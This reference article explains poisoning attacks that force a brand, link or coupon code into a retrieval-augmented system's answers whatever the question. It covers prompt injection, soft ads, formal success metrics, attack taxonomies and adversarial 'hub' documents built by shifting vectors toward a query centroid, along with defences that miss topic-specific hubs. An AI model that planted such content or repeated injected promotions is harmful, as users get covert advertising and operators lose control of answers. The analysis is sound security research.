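# Attacks that force a brand or message into a retrieval-augmented AI system's answers, whatever the question

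## What the attack is and how retrieval makes it possible

A retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system finds documents relevant to a question and gives them to a language model, which writes the answer. An enforced-information attack plants material where the system will find it, so that a chosen brand, link or claim keeps appearing in the answers, even when the question is unrelated.

Suppose a patient asks a hospital's chatbot how much salt a person with high blood pressure can safely eat. The chatbot gives a sound answer, but it also recommends a meal-delivery service and gives a coupon code for the first order. The hospital has no deal with the service. Someone outside the hospital wrote a document containing the promotion, the hospital's software took it in along with thousands of others, and the language model repeated the promotion in its answer. This hypothetical case is close to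 one that Clop and Teglia (2024) tried on three language models in *Backdoored Retrievers for Prompt Injection Attacks on Retrieval Augmented Generation*. They counted the attack as a success whenever the coupon code appeared and did not score the rest of the answer, so the good advice about salt is an assumption. An attacker would want the advice to be good, because a user who gets sensible advice has less reason to doubt the recommendation beside it.

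### From question to answer

A language model on its own can draw only on its training data, which goes out of date. Clop and Teglia give the example of a model that still names France as the most recent football World Cup winner after Argentina's victory in 2022. Retraining a large model takes months and a great deal of money, while adding a document to a database costs almost nothing, which is much of RAG's appeal. *Poisoning the Neighborhood* (Chen, Wang and Zhang, 2026) lists Microsoft 365 Copilot, GitHub Copilot and Amazon Bedrock among the systems that use RAG.

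Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Security and Privacy*, break the process into eight steps, which fall into a retrieval phase and a generation phase. It starts with the knowledge base, the store of documents that the system searches. An encoder, which is a neural network that turns text into a list of numbers, converts each document into a vector, and the system stores these vectors. Training has shaped the encoder so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. When a query $q$ arrives, the system turns it into a vector too, and the retriever scores each document $d$ against it:

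$$S(q, d) = \mathrm{Sim}(f_Q(q), f_T(d))$$

Here $f_Q$ and $f_T$ are the encoders for queries and documents (some retrievers use the same one for both), and Sim is typically the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The retriever returns the $k$ documents with the highest scores. The system then pastes the query and those documents into a single prompt, usually with standing instructions from the developer, and a language model, called the generator, writes its answer from that prompt.

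The score measures only closeness of meaning, not who wrote a document or whether it is true. In this basic design, the retriever returns $k$ documents even when none of them fits the question, unless the developer has added a cut-off. A planted document can therefore be retrieved even if it matches the query poorly, as long as it scores higher than the lowest-scoring document that would otherwise have made the list.

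Deployed systems are often more complicated than this. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline with a reranker between the retriever and the generator. The retriever supplies ten candidates, and a second model re-orders them by comparing them more closely with the query and passes only the best five to the generator. Systems with large knowledge bases also rarely compare the query with every document. They use an approximate index, commonly HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world), which links each document's vector to some of its neighbours and follows those links towards the query. With 500,000 documents, Chen and colleagues measured 70.5 milliseconds per query for the exhaustive comparison and 0.7 for HNSW. But the HNSW search visits only part of the collection, and a planted document it doesn't visit cannot enter the answer, however high it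 would have scored. An experiment that leaves out the reranker and the approximate index can therefore overstate an attack's reach in a large deployed system.

### Why the model cannot reliably tell data from instructions

The generator receives the developer's instructions, the user's question and the retrieved documents as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments a language model operates on. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) explains that the same network layers process the tokens from all three sources, and that the architecture has no hard boundary between them. This allows prompt injection, in which the model follows text in its input as an instruction although the system's designers meant it as data.

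The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that uses a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in the CV that instructs the model to approve it. Security researchers call this technique indirect prompt injection because the candidate never touches the recruiter's software. Every prompt injection through a retrieved document is indirect in this way.

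The article's title refers to an older attack, in which someone types database commands into a form field and the database runs them. Programmers solved that problem with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database will never treat a field's contents as a command. No such guarantee is possible in a language model, because it only predicts the next token from the tokens so far. Developers can wrap retrieved documents in tags, label them as untrusted, or train the model to prioritise the developer's instructions. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes delimiters and role labels as useful engineering but not a security boundary.

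How much this matters in practice is less settled. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) claims to prove that perfect prevention is impossible in models that represent instructions and data in the same vector space and enforce no separation between them. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely ever to be fully 'solved'" (reported in Fortune, 2025). Neither claim rules out a very low failure rate, and some models now have a low one. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives benchmark figures from July 2026 in which attackers succeeded within fifteen attempts 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Because current models differ this much, a success rate measured on one is a poor guide to another, and figures from the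 small open models of 2024 deserve particular caution.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that hostile data can corrupt a system's behaviour even when the model follows no outside instruction. A planted page might state that dietitians favour a certain meal service. Such a page is a soft ad, promotional text that reads as ordinary information and contains no instruction to the model, and a generator that answers faithfully from its documents may well repeat it. The claim need not be the majority view among the retrieved documents. *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* (2026) cites research in which RAG systems leaned towards the better-supported of two conflicting claims, but the other could still appear in the answer. Attackers also seem to be moving towards methods that fall between direct commands and soft ads. OpenAI's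 *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that, in the company's experience, the most effective real-world injections increasingly resemble social engineering.

### The two conditions

A poisoned document, one that the attacker has placed in the knowledge base, works only if the retriever selects it and the generator then bases its answer on it. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) set out these two conditions in *PoisonedRAG*. Their attack aimed to produce one chosen wrong answer to one chosen question, such as "Tim Cook" when a user asks who runs OpenAI.

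- **Retrieval condition.** The document must be among the $k$ that the retriever returns for the query. If it isn't, it cannot influence the answer.
- **Effectiveness condition.** Once in the prompt, the document must change the output in the way the attacker wants. Zou and colleagues call this the generation condition; the name used here comes from Clop and Teglia.

Any attack that works through a document must meet the retrieval condition. The generation condition is less strict than it looks. Zou and colleagues tested it by giving the generator only the poisoned document, reasoning that a text that works alone will probably also work alongside others. This is a sensible shortcut for building an attack, but a document that works alone can fail beside nine unpoisoned ones, and several documents that are too weak individually might produce the attacker's answer together. Chen and colleagues,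 who restate the two conditions as a retrieval-side and a generation-side goal, therefore try to get as many of their documents as possible into the same prompt.

The conditions can also conflict. A document that only repeats the user's question would score very high with the retriever but give the generator no new information. Zou and colleagues therefore built each document from two pieces, one to get it retrieved and one to carry the payload, which is either the content itself or the instruction to include it. A payload can also weaken the match that got the document retrieved. Yin and colleagues added attack text to product listings that had previously ranked last in the reranker's list of ten. When they reran retrieval, about a fifth of the listings no longer made the list.

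For enforced information, the retrieval condition is much harder to meet, because the document must be retrieved for many different queries, most of them about something else. The effectiveness condition is arguably easier to meet, because the generator can keep a correct answer and only has to add something to it.

### Two goals, and no settled name for one of them

Arzanipour and colleagues state the idea most clearly, in a short passage on data poisoning in their September 2025 paper. They write that an attacker may poison a RAG system either to make it produce harmful, misleading or false output, or to force specific content, such as a brand or a phrase, into its answers "even when the injected content is unrelated to the user's query". The paper gives formal definitions but runs no experiment on either goal.

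Both attacks can have a commercial motive. Zou and colleagues already listed biased product recommendations among the uses of their attack, but there the user has asked for a recommendation and gets a corrupt one. In the enforced case, the promotion appears even when the user asked about something unrelated, such as salt.

Other researchers have studied the second goal, or something near it, under different names. Clop and Teglia write of advertising. *Attacking LLMs and AI Agents* (2025) uses "Advertisement Embedding Attacks", and Chen and colleagues, in October 2026, introduced "entity-claim promotion" for documents that all push the same product with the same claimed benefit across a topic. Other terms include content promotion, spam, soft ads and recommendation poisoning, so a search for any one term will miss most of the literature. Some surveys of the field leave the goal out. The attack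 objectives listed in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) include denial of service, jailbreaking and opinion manipulation, but not advertising. *RAG Poisoning*, an entry in the catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the American non-profit MITRE, defines the technique by where the attacker plants the content and leaves the purpose open.

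### Who could plant the content, and where

The simplest entry point is the public web, since anyone who can publish a page can offer a document to a system that indexes web pages. With editable sites such as Wikipedia, the attacker doesn't need to build a site that crawlers will visit. Zou and colleagues cite an earlier study's conservative estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents, though making an edit is easier than keeping it in place. Chen and colleagues assume an attacker with no more access than this, who places a few documents in public or third-party sources and waits for the target to index them.

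Private knowledge bases are harder to reach from outside, but an insider can add a file, and many organisations invite strangers to send them documents, such as the CV in David C's example. Attackers can also use shared documents. Fortune describes demonstrations in which a few words hidden in a Google Doc changed an AI agent's behaviour.

An attacker can also tamper with the components. In Clop and Teglia's experiment, a hypothetical victim fine-tuned (trained further) a retriever on a dataset in which the attacker had paired questions on a chosen topic with a single poisoned document. The retriever learned to return that document whenever the topic came up. Its precision on ordinary questions improved about as much as it would have with clean data, so a developer monitoring that figure would not have noticed the attack. This attack requires the victim to get both the training data and the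 document from the attacker. *Attacking LLMs and AI Agents* considers another route, platforms where anyone can publish a language model for others to download. If the promotion is built into the model, the attack needs no poisoned document and no longer depends on retrieval.

Assistant memory can have a similar effect. Many AI assistants save notes about a user, for instance that she is vegetarian or prefers short answers, and add them to later conversations. If an attacker gets the assistant to save a note that a certain company is the user's preferred source, and the assistant adds all its notes to every conversation, the note will be in the prompt whatever the user asks. If the assistant adds only relevant notes, the planted note has to be relevant to the question, much as a poisoned document has to be retrieved. A planted note reaches only one user, while a poisoned document can reach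 everyone who queries the knowledge base, but the note may stay in place until the user checks what the assistant has saved. Microsoft has reported attempts to plant such notes in deployed assistants.

### The difference from search optimisation

Companies have tried for decades to rank higher in search results, and they now try to do the same in AI answers, a practice called generative engine optimisation. Yin and colleagues describe it as ranging from honest rewriting of a page to covert prompt injection. Even the dishonest methods are used to compete for a high place in answers to relevant questions, whereas an enforced-information attack inserts its content whatever the question. In *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility*, Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024) added an optimised string to the product data of a fictitious $199 coffee machine and asked a model to recommend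 affordable ones. The model had almost never suggested that machine before, but with the string in place it usually put the machine first. The user got bad advice, but it was still about the coffee machines she had asked for, while an enforced-information attack would put the same machine into an answer about blood pressure.

Many promotions are partly relevant to the question. Clop and Teglia tried to promote a meal service in answers to questions on nutrition, where an advertisement for healthy food is off the point but not absurd, and Chen and colleagues also stay within a topic. The further the promotion strays from the question, the less the attacker can rely on the retriever, which is built to find documents that match the question.

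## How forcing content everywhere differs from producing one wrong answer

Arzanipour and colleagues describe the two goals, then formally define data poisoning. Their definition covers both a false answer and a forced brand name, but it extends only as far as retrieval, and the two differ only after that step.

### Definitions 4 and 5

Definition 4 starts from the original knowledge base $\mathcal{D}$ and a set of poisoned documents $\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{poi}}$. After the attacker adds them, the knowledge base is $\mathcal{D}' = \mathcal{D} \cup \mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{poi}}$. For a query $q^*$, which the paper calls the trigger query, the attack succeeds if

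$$\mathcal{R}(q^*; \mathcal{D}') \cap \mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{poi}} \neq \emptyset$$

Here $\mathcal{R}(q^*; \mathcal{D}')$ is the set of documents the retriever returns. The attack succeeds if at least one of them is poisoned.

This condition covers only retrieval, not what the generator does with the document. Suppose the retriever returns the meal-service document when a patient asks about salt. The model might ignore the document, add the coupon code to a sound answer, or answer that salt is harmless. Definition 4 counts all three outcomes as the same success, even though the answer doesn't change in the first. Arzanipour and colleagues later describe what an attacker may want from the generator, including brand mentions, but they don't include these goals in the test. The formula also covers only a single query, $q^*$. An attacker who wants a brand in every answer has no particular query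 in mind, and the formula doesn't measure how many queries retrieve the document.

Definition 5 widens the target from one query to a set. The attacker chooses trigger tokens $T = \{t_1, \dots, t_m\}$, which are common words associated with a topic. Out of all possible queries $Q$, the trigger queries are those that contain at least one of these words:

$$Q_T = \{q \in Q : q \text{ contains at least one of } t_1, \dots, t_m\}$$

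A query outside $Q_T$ gets normal retrieval and a normal answer. A query inside it activates the attack, for which the attacker has made a document $p_a$ as similar to the query as possible:

$$p_a^* = \arg\max_{p_a} \ \mathrm{sim}(E(p_a), E(q))$$

$E$ is the encoder and sim is the retriever's similarity measure. The formula is best read as describing an attacker who writes documents for the trigger queries they expect. Read literally, it has the attacker write a new document for each incoming query, which is impossible if the document has to be in the knowledge base before anyone asks.

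Definition 5 could describe an attack on all queries only if the attacker picked triggers such as "what" and "the", so that $Q_T$ included almost all of $Q$. But a retriever that compares meanings doesn't look up words. Two questions that share the word "the" may have nothing else in common, so a document close to one need not be close to the other.

### Coverage and inclusion rate

The two goals differ in what the attacker holds fixed. A single-answer attack fixes one query and one false answer, and the natural measure is how often the system gives that answer to that query. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, define targeted poisoning this way and average over a list of queries. Each query $q_i$ has its own false answer $a_i$ and its own batch of poisoned documents, so the attacker's work grows with the length of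 the list. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, report that PoisonedRAG plants five passages per query. At that rate, changing the answers to 1,000 questions takes 5,000 passages.

In an enforced-information attack, the attacker fixes the content and lets the queries vary. The formulation that follows is this reference's own and doesn't come from any of the papers discussed here. Let $\Pi$ be the distribution of queries that users actually send, $c$ the attacker's content and $y$ the system's answer to a query $q$. Then

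$$\text{coverage} = \Pr_{q \sim \Pi}\left[\mathcal{R}(q; \mathcal{D}') \cap \mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{poi}} \neq \emptyset\right]$$

$$\text{inclusion rate} = \Pr_{q \sim \Pi}\left[c \text{ appears in } y \mid \mathcal{R}(q; \mathcal{D}') \cap \mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{poi}} \neq \emptyset\right]$$

Coverage applies Definition 4's test to all the traffic instead of one query, and measures the share of queries for which the retriever returns a poisoned document. The inclusion rate is the share of those queries whose answers contain the content. Multiplying the two gives the share of all answers in which the retriever returned a poisoned document and the content appeared. This holds even if retrieval and inclusion are not independent, because the inclusion rate is measured only on queries that retrieved a poisoned document.

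The nearest precedent, *MIRAGE* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025), defines the attacker's objective as an expected value over a distribution of queries. For each query, it multiplies an indicator for retrieval (1 if the retriever returns the poisoned document, otherwise 0) by an indicator for generation (1 if the answer supports the false version of a fact, otherwise 0). The distribution contains only questions about that fact, or about the facts in one source document. *MIRAGE* calls the attack "query-agnostic" because the attacker doesn't know in advance what users will type, but the objective doesn't cover questions about other subjects.

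A well-known brand turns up in some answers without any attack, so an experimenter has to run the same queries on the clean knowledge base and subtract the result. High coverage doesn't by itself show that the content reached unrelated questions. If a fifth of a hospital chatbot's queries concern diet, a document that the retriever returns for every diet question and no others has 20% coverage. To show that an attack works whatever the question, the experimenter has to compute coverage separately for queries unrelated to the content.

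### An invented example

In this example, all numbers are invented. A RAG system receives 10,000 queries a day. One attacker targets a question that users ask 20 times a day and makes the system give a false answer 95% of the time. Another attacker plants a promotion with 30% coverage and a 40% inclusion rate.

| | Single-answer attack | Enforced-information attack |
|---|---|---|
| Queries within reach per day | 20 | 3,000 |
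| Success among those queries | 95% | 40% |
| Altered answers per day | 19 | 1,200 |
| Share of all answers | 0.19% | 12% |
| Chance that a user who asks 10 questions sees it | 1.9% | 72% |

The single-answer attack has more than twice the success rate, but the enforced-information attack alters 63 times as many answers. Even with coverage of 1% and an inclusion rate of 19%, the enforced-information attack would alter as many answers as the single-answer attack. Success rates from papers on the two kinds of attack therefore can't be compared without knowing how many queries each rate refers to. The number of altered answers doesn't measure harm either, because 19 wrong answers about a drug dose could do more damage than 1,200 answers containing coupon codes.

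The 72% in the last row is $1 - 0.88^{10}$, since each answer has an 88% chance of being free of the promotion. This treats a user's ten questions as independent draws from the whole day's traffic, but real users don't ask questions that way. Someone who has just received a diagnosis may ask ten questions about it. In an extreme case, three users in ten ask only questions that bring up the poisoned document, and the other seven never do. Coverage is still 30% and the system still produces 1,200 altered answers, but only about 30% of users ever see the promotion, and it appears in four out of ten of their answers on average. If the overall rate stays at 12% and each user's own answers are independent, such differences between users can only lower the 72%, because the promotion appears more often to people who have already seen it.

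The answers a user gets may not be independent of each other, though. Earlier answers in a conversation are often still in the prompt, so the model may repeat a recommendation, or leave it out because it has already made it. The system may also rewrite a query based on earlier turns before sending it to the retriever. Zhang and colleagues found that existing poisoning attacks worked less well against multi-turn systems than against single questions. They didn't test promotions, but the result is a reason not to extrapolate from single questions to whole conversations.

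### From one query to all queries

Between a single query and all queries there are several intermediate cases, and much of the published work is on these.

The black-box version of PoisonedRAG, which needs no access to the retriever, has a narrow target. It puts the exact target question at the start of the poisoned document. Chen, He and colleagues target a fact, however the question about it is worded. They have a language model write questions about the fact in six roles, from a novice who uses broad introductory terms to an analyst, and then work some of these questions into the prose of a single document. A wider version of the attack targets every factual claim in a source document, such as a medical report.

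Attacks on a topic are wider still. *Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one called BadRAG, whose triggers are groups of related terms. For the Republican Party in the United States, these include "Governor", "Red States" and "Pro-Life". The attacker optimises a passage to be similar to queries that contain such terms and, for stealth, dissimilar to all others. According to the paper, researchers judge a triggered attack partly by how rarely the retriever returns the passage for ordinary queries. They report the percentage of clean queries with at least one adversarial passage among the top 1, 10 or 50 results, which is the attack's coverage of queries outside the topic. An attacker using triggers wants this percentage close to zero, while someone who wants a brand in every answer wants it as high as possible.

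How widely the content appears is separate from whether it fits the question. An attacker could choose "blood pressure" as the trigger and promote a coffee machine, so that the content appeared only in answers about blood pressure but was out of place in all of them.

To force content into answers on any topic, the attacker needs a document that is retrieved for nearly every query. Xu and colleagues describe a method called AGGD (approximate greedy gradient descent) as a search for a universal passage that acts as "an always-on retrieval lure across unseen queries and domains". Whether such a passage can exist depends on how the encoder arranges vectors, so it has to be tested by experiment. *PIDP-Attack* (2026) avoids the need for a universal passage by also changing the query. The attacker plants passages that match a question of the attacker's own choosing, and appends a suffix to whatever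 the user types, on any topic, to steer retrieval towards those passages. But this requires some way to change the query between the user and the retriever, which a person who can only publish a web page doesn't have. The attack also aims to make the system give the answer to the attacker's question, while a promotion can leave the user's answer intact.

### How the two attacks differ in practice

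A single-answer attack succeeds only if it makes an answer wrong, so a developer who tests the system on the affected question will see the failure. An enforced-information attack can leave every answer correct, which makes it easy to miss with common scoring methods. Ni and colleagues note that researchers often check whether the expected words occur somewhere in the response, because "Sam Altman" and a full sentence naming him are equally good answers when the question is who runs OpenAI. A sentence naming him followed by a coupon code would also pass. A developer could catch the promotion by searching the answers for it, but would have to know what to search for.

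The attack can also make the answer wrong as a side effect, because a poisoned document takes up one of the $k$ retrieved places and may push out the only document that contained the answer. In a system that retrieves five documents for each query, one poisoned document makes up a fifth of the evidence.

The other documents in the knowledge base also affect the two kinds of attack differently. When Zhang and colleagues added many more documents with correct answers to their test collections, the attacks became much less effective. Some of this drop occurred because the extra documents displaced poisoned ones at retrieval, which would also make a promotion less likely to appear. But correct documents also contradict a false answer, while nothing in a hospital's files contradicts the claim that a meal service has a discount code.

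Forced content is easier to notice than a false answer. To spot a false answer, a user has to know the right one or check it, but anyone can see that a coffee machine recommendation is out of place in a hospital chatbot's answer about blood pressure. However, users are accustomed to advertising and may assume the hospital has made a deal to promote the machine, so they could notice the content without recognizing the attack.

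An attacker who plants one false answer gains only when a user asks that question. A promoter gets some value each time the brand or message appears, so it can appear in a small share of answers and still be worthwhile if the attack works across many different questions. This repetition also leaves a pattern in the system's logs. One false answer to a rare question looks like an ordinary model error, but the same company name in answers about salt, parking and visiting hours is hard to explain as an accident. An operator must compare answers across queries to find this pattern, but doesn't need to know which answers are correct.

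Chen, He and colleagues compare earlier attacks by what the attacker must know about the queries. PoisonedRAG and several others need the exact query, while BadRAG and other topic-based attacks need to know the kind of query. An attack on all queries has no particular question or topic to target, but in practice the attacker must still place the document near the questions people ask. That takes either a good sample of those questions or access to the retriever. Zhang and colleagues list three triggered attacks that work without knowledge of the exact query, and all three require access to the retriever's parameters. In *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026) note that UniC-RAG, which clusters sampled queries and optimises a small shared set of texts to cover them, depends on how well the sample represents the queries the attacker wants to reach.

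An operator who learns of a false answer can find and delete the documents behind it, but other questions that nobody has reported stay poisoned. With enforced information, one document may affect 1,200 answers a day, and each of them can help the operator find it, because the document to delete is probably one that the affected answers have in common. Deleting it stops the promotion in all of them, except where copies have already been saved in assistant memory.

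Automatic filters may have more trouble with content forced into every answer. Arzanipour and colleagues describe a defence that suppresses documents retrieved almost exclusively for a small set of queries, on the theory that adversarial documents target few queries. A document retrieved for every query would pass this filter. A filter could instead look for documents retrieved for unusually many queries, but it would have to spare legitimate ones, such as a hospital's general information page.

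### Where existing taxonomies place it

None of the main classifications of RAG attacks has a category for fixed content in answers to arbitrary queries, though one comes close.

Zhang and colleagues sort thirteen attacks by three goals. Targeted poisoning produces a chosen answer to a chosen query. Denial of service makes the system refuse to answer, for instance with "I don't know". Triggered denial of service produces the refusal whenever a query contains a certain phrase. One could try to file a promotion under targeted poisoning by setting the chosen answer for each query to "the correct answer plus the coupon code", but the attacker would then have to list every query in advance. The definition of triggered denial of service is closer in form, because it uses an expected value over a distribution of queries:

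$$\mathbb{E}_{q^t \sim \pi_{q^t}}\left[\mathbb{1}\left(y = a\right)\right]$$

Here $q^t$ is a query that contains the trigger $t$, $\pi_{q^t}$ is the distribution of such queries, $y$ is the system's answer and $a$ is the refusal. To turn this into a definition of enforced information, the distribution would have to include queries without the trigger, and the test would have to check whether $y$ contains the attacker's content rather than whether it equals $a$. The benchmark doesn't include such an attack.

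In an August 2026 survey, Tran and colleagues divide attacks into targeted and untargeted. A targeted attack steers the system towards a predefined response when a designated query arrives. An untargeted attack makes the system less reliable across diverse queries, without any predefined response. A forced brand name fits neither description, since the response is predefined and the queries are not. Whether the attacker fixes the output is a separate question from whether the attacker fixes the queries, but the division covers only cases where the attacker fixes both or neither. The survey took this scheme from Ni and colleagues, whose untargeted category consists of jailbreaks, attacks that get a model to produce content its safety training should prevent. Tran and colleagues also file both categories under "accuracy attacks", separate from privacy and fairness, but a correct answer with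 an advertisement attached isn't clearly an attack on accuracy.

*Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives a general algorithm for data poisoning that takes a preset target query and a target response as inputs, so an attacker with no particular query in mind couldn't run it.

The SLOT taxonomy of Xu and colleagues fits this distinction best. It labels each attack by surface, objective and target (the L stands for the layer at which a defence acts). An attack's objective is integrity if it makes the system produce, retrieve or act on content the attacker chooses. The content doesn't have to be false, so a promotion qualifies. The target is T1 for a finite set of queries that the attacker knows beforehand, and T2 for an aggregate effect over unknown future queries. A poisoned document that promotes a brand whatever the question would therefore be an integrity attack with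 target T2, entering through the knowledge base.

Even so, T2 fits only loosely, because it doesn't separate topic-wide attacks from universal ones. Xu and colleagues explain it for integrity attacks in terms of future queries "about an attacker-specified entity, topic, or claim". On that wording, a document that promotes a meal service in answers about nutrition is T2, but it is unclear whether one that does so in answers about parking is too.

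Classifications of individual methods also conflict. Zhang and colleagues list AGGD as a targeted attack that requires the attacker to know the query, and Tran and colleagues call it targeted as well, but Xu and colleagues describe it as a lure across unseen queries. They probably disagree because AGGD is a procedure for choosing words, which an attacker can aim at one query or at thousands. If so, the label describes the experiment rather than the method, and readers have to check which queries the researchers tested to know whether a result bears on enforced information.

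By Xu and colleagues' count, which runs to the end of April 2026, no defence in their survey is aimed mainly at an attacker who plants content for queries nobody can list in advance. Of the 135 works they classify, 64 are mainly about attacks, and 31 of those are T2. Only 2 of the 56 works on defences are T2, and both protect private data from leaking. The one mainly T2 work among the 15 evaluation studies also concerns the extraction of private data.

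## Experiments on retrieval: can one document come up for unrelated questions?

Even without an attack, a retriever can return the same document for questions about salt, parking and visiting hours. In the high-dimensional spaces that encoders use, a few items have vectors close to those of far more queries than their content warrants, so the retriever returns them for many unrelated questions. Search researchers call this effect hubness and the items hubs. Natural hubs are a nuisance that developers try to suppress, but a hub built on purpose would give an attacker high coverage with a single document.

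### The geometry of a hub

Suppose that every query vector has the form

$$q = 0.6u + 0.8v$$

where $u$ and $v$ have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. All queries share the direction $u$, while $v$ is particular to each one. For a hospital chatbot, $u$ might reflect what patients' questions have in common, such as their style and medical setting, and $v$ the subject of one question, such as salt. The weights give $q$ a length of 1, because $0.36 + 0.64 = 1$.

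A document placed exactly at $u$ scores 0.6 with every query, whatever the subject. An ordinary document has the same common part and a subject direction of its own, $w$, so its vector is $0.6u + 0.8w$ and its score is

$$q \cdot d = 0.36 + 0.64\,(v \cdot w)$$

Here $v \cdot w$ is 1 if the document's subject matches the query's exactly and 0 if the two are unrelated. A perfect match scores 1.0, and an unrelated document scores 0.36. The ordinary document outscores the hub only when $v \cdot w$ exceeds 0.375.

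So the hub ranks below any document that fits the question well and above all the rest, which puts it first when no document matches closely. If the retriever returns five documents, the hub is among them unless at least five others score above 0.375. If a hospital had eight good leaflets on salt and blood pressure, they would keep the hub out of answers about salt. A question about parking, which only one leaflet covers, would bring up that leaflet first and the hub second.

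The hub's strength also depends on how much the queries share. If the common part has weight $a$ instead of 0.6, the hub scores $a$, and an ordinary document beats it when $v \cdot w$ exceeds $a/(1+a)$. At $a = 0.2$ this threshold falls to about 0.17, which even a loosely related document might exceed.

### Hubs made from pictures and sounds

Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, turned ordinary images and sound clips into hubs. They attacked encoders such as ImageBind and CLIP, which represent pictures and text as vectors in one shared space. This lets a user find a photograph by typing a description. (A different group, also led by a Zhang, wrote the benchmark of poisoning attacks.)

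Their method follows the worked example closely. They picked 100 captions at random, scaled each caption's vector to length 1 and took the average:

$$c = \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{q \in Q} \frac{\theta(q)}{\|\theta(q)\|}$$

Here $Q$ is the sample of captions and $\theta$ is the encoder. The average, called the centroid $c$, serves as $u$. The attack then adjusted an image's pixels over 1,000 steps to move its vector towards $c$, changing each pixel value by at most 16/255 of its range, or about 6%. A person still sees the original picture, which could be an advertisement.

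The main test used 5,000 photographs with five captions each. One altered image became the top result for 21,136 of the 25,000 captions, while the unaltered image that came first most often did so for 102. Across 100 altered images, the average was 85.1% of captions. The correct photograph came first for 48.4% of captions before the attack and 10.9% after it, but it stayed in the top ten almost as often as before, because the altered image takes up only one place. A RAG system that passes several results to its generator would usually still include the correct one.

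The success rate levelled off at around 100 sample captions. When Zhang and colleagues targeted the most central real caption instead of the average, the rate fell from 85.1% to 11.8%. A fall like this is expected from the worked example, where a document that matches one query exactly scores only about 0.36 with an unrelated one.

The measured similarities also fit the example, but they show that this was an unusually easy target. In ImageBind, the centre of all the captions had an average cosine similarity of 0.454 with the individual captions, while photographs averaged only 0.311 with their own correct captions. An altered image averaged 0.392 with captions in general, higher than the correct photographs' average. This is possible because the encoder keeps pictures and text in separate regions. A random image has a similarity of 0.014 with the average text, so ordinary photographs have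 almost none of the component that captions share.

A text RAG system compares text with text, where ordinary documents do have the common component. The nearest equivalent in the paper is searching for images with an image, and there the hubs performed much worse. With ImageBind, a hub came first for 5.5% of queries and reached the top five for 62.2%, but the gallery held only 200 pictures of birds, so the top five made up 2.5% of it. The figure for 25,000 captions is therefore a poor estimate of how often a system searching a hospital's files would retrieve one planted document.

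### What the attacker has to know

In the main tests, the attackers knew the encoder and had a sample of real queries. Without either one, the results became much more uneven.

To test the first condition, Zhang and colleagues built hubs on three encoders and tried them on a fourth. The hubs ranked first for about 77% of captions when the target was ImageBind and 76% when it was one version of CLIP. These two share their core image encoder, so in both cases the encoders used to build the hubs included a near copy of the target. Against the other two encoders, the rate was 0.2% or less. Refining a hub by sending up to 100,000 requests to an unknown encoder worked weakly on all four, with the best result ranking first for 5.0% of captions.

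They also attacked an image search application by Pinecone, a company that sells vector databases. The application used a proprietary variant of CLIP, and they had only the public versions. Their hub was the top result for 7.5% of queries and among the first five for 31.7%. An image placed at random would be among the first five for about 2.5%. This is evidence that an attacker doesn't need the exact model, but the application was a small tutorial demonstration, which they ran on the same 200 bird pictures.

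The attack also worked less well when the attacker didn't know the queries, because a centroid computed from a different kind of text can be far from the centroid of the real queries. Zhang and colleagues computed the centroid from other collections of captions and tested the hub on the original 25,000. The hub was the top result for 35.8% of them when the centroid came from captions of general video clips, and for 4.8% when it came from descriptions of birds.

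### Hubs for one topic, and why the usual remedy misses them

The same method can produce a hub for a single topic if the sample contains only queries on that topic. Zhang and colleagues grouped the captions into 1,000 clusters by meaning and made hubs for individual clusters. Each hub was the top result for every caption in its cluster and reached the top ten for 18.4% of captions overall. Hubs made for a single word, such as the name of an object, were the top result for only 28.6% of captions containing that word but almost never appeared for other captions.

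Developers already have methods to suppress natural hubs. Zhang and colleagues tested one called querybank normalisation, which stores a bank of typical queries and lowers the score of items that match them unusually well. Against hubs aimed at all queries, it reduced the top-result rate from 85.1% to 0% and the top-ten rate from 99.0% to 12.2%. With a version that stores fewer queries, the top-ten rate was 45.2%. Both versions need new calculations when documents are added, so a system that runs them only periodically leaves each new hub unchecked until the next update.

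The remedy largely failed against single-topic hubs. Word-based hubs still ranked first for 22.9% of their captions, and cluster-based hubs for 95.3%. Both kinds stand out on only a small share of the stored queries, so the method lowers their scores only slightly.

This matters for an enforced-information attack because the attacker can plant more than one hub. Planting a hub for each of many topics, all with the same advertisement, could cover most questions while each hub looked like a document about its own subject. Zhang and colleagues planted one hub at a time, so they didn't test this. Attacks on text similarly divide the questions among several planted texts, partly because one text is rarely retrieved for enough of them.

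### Planted passages in text collections

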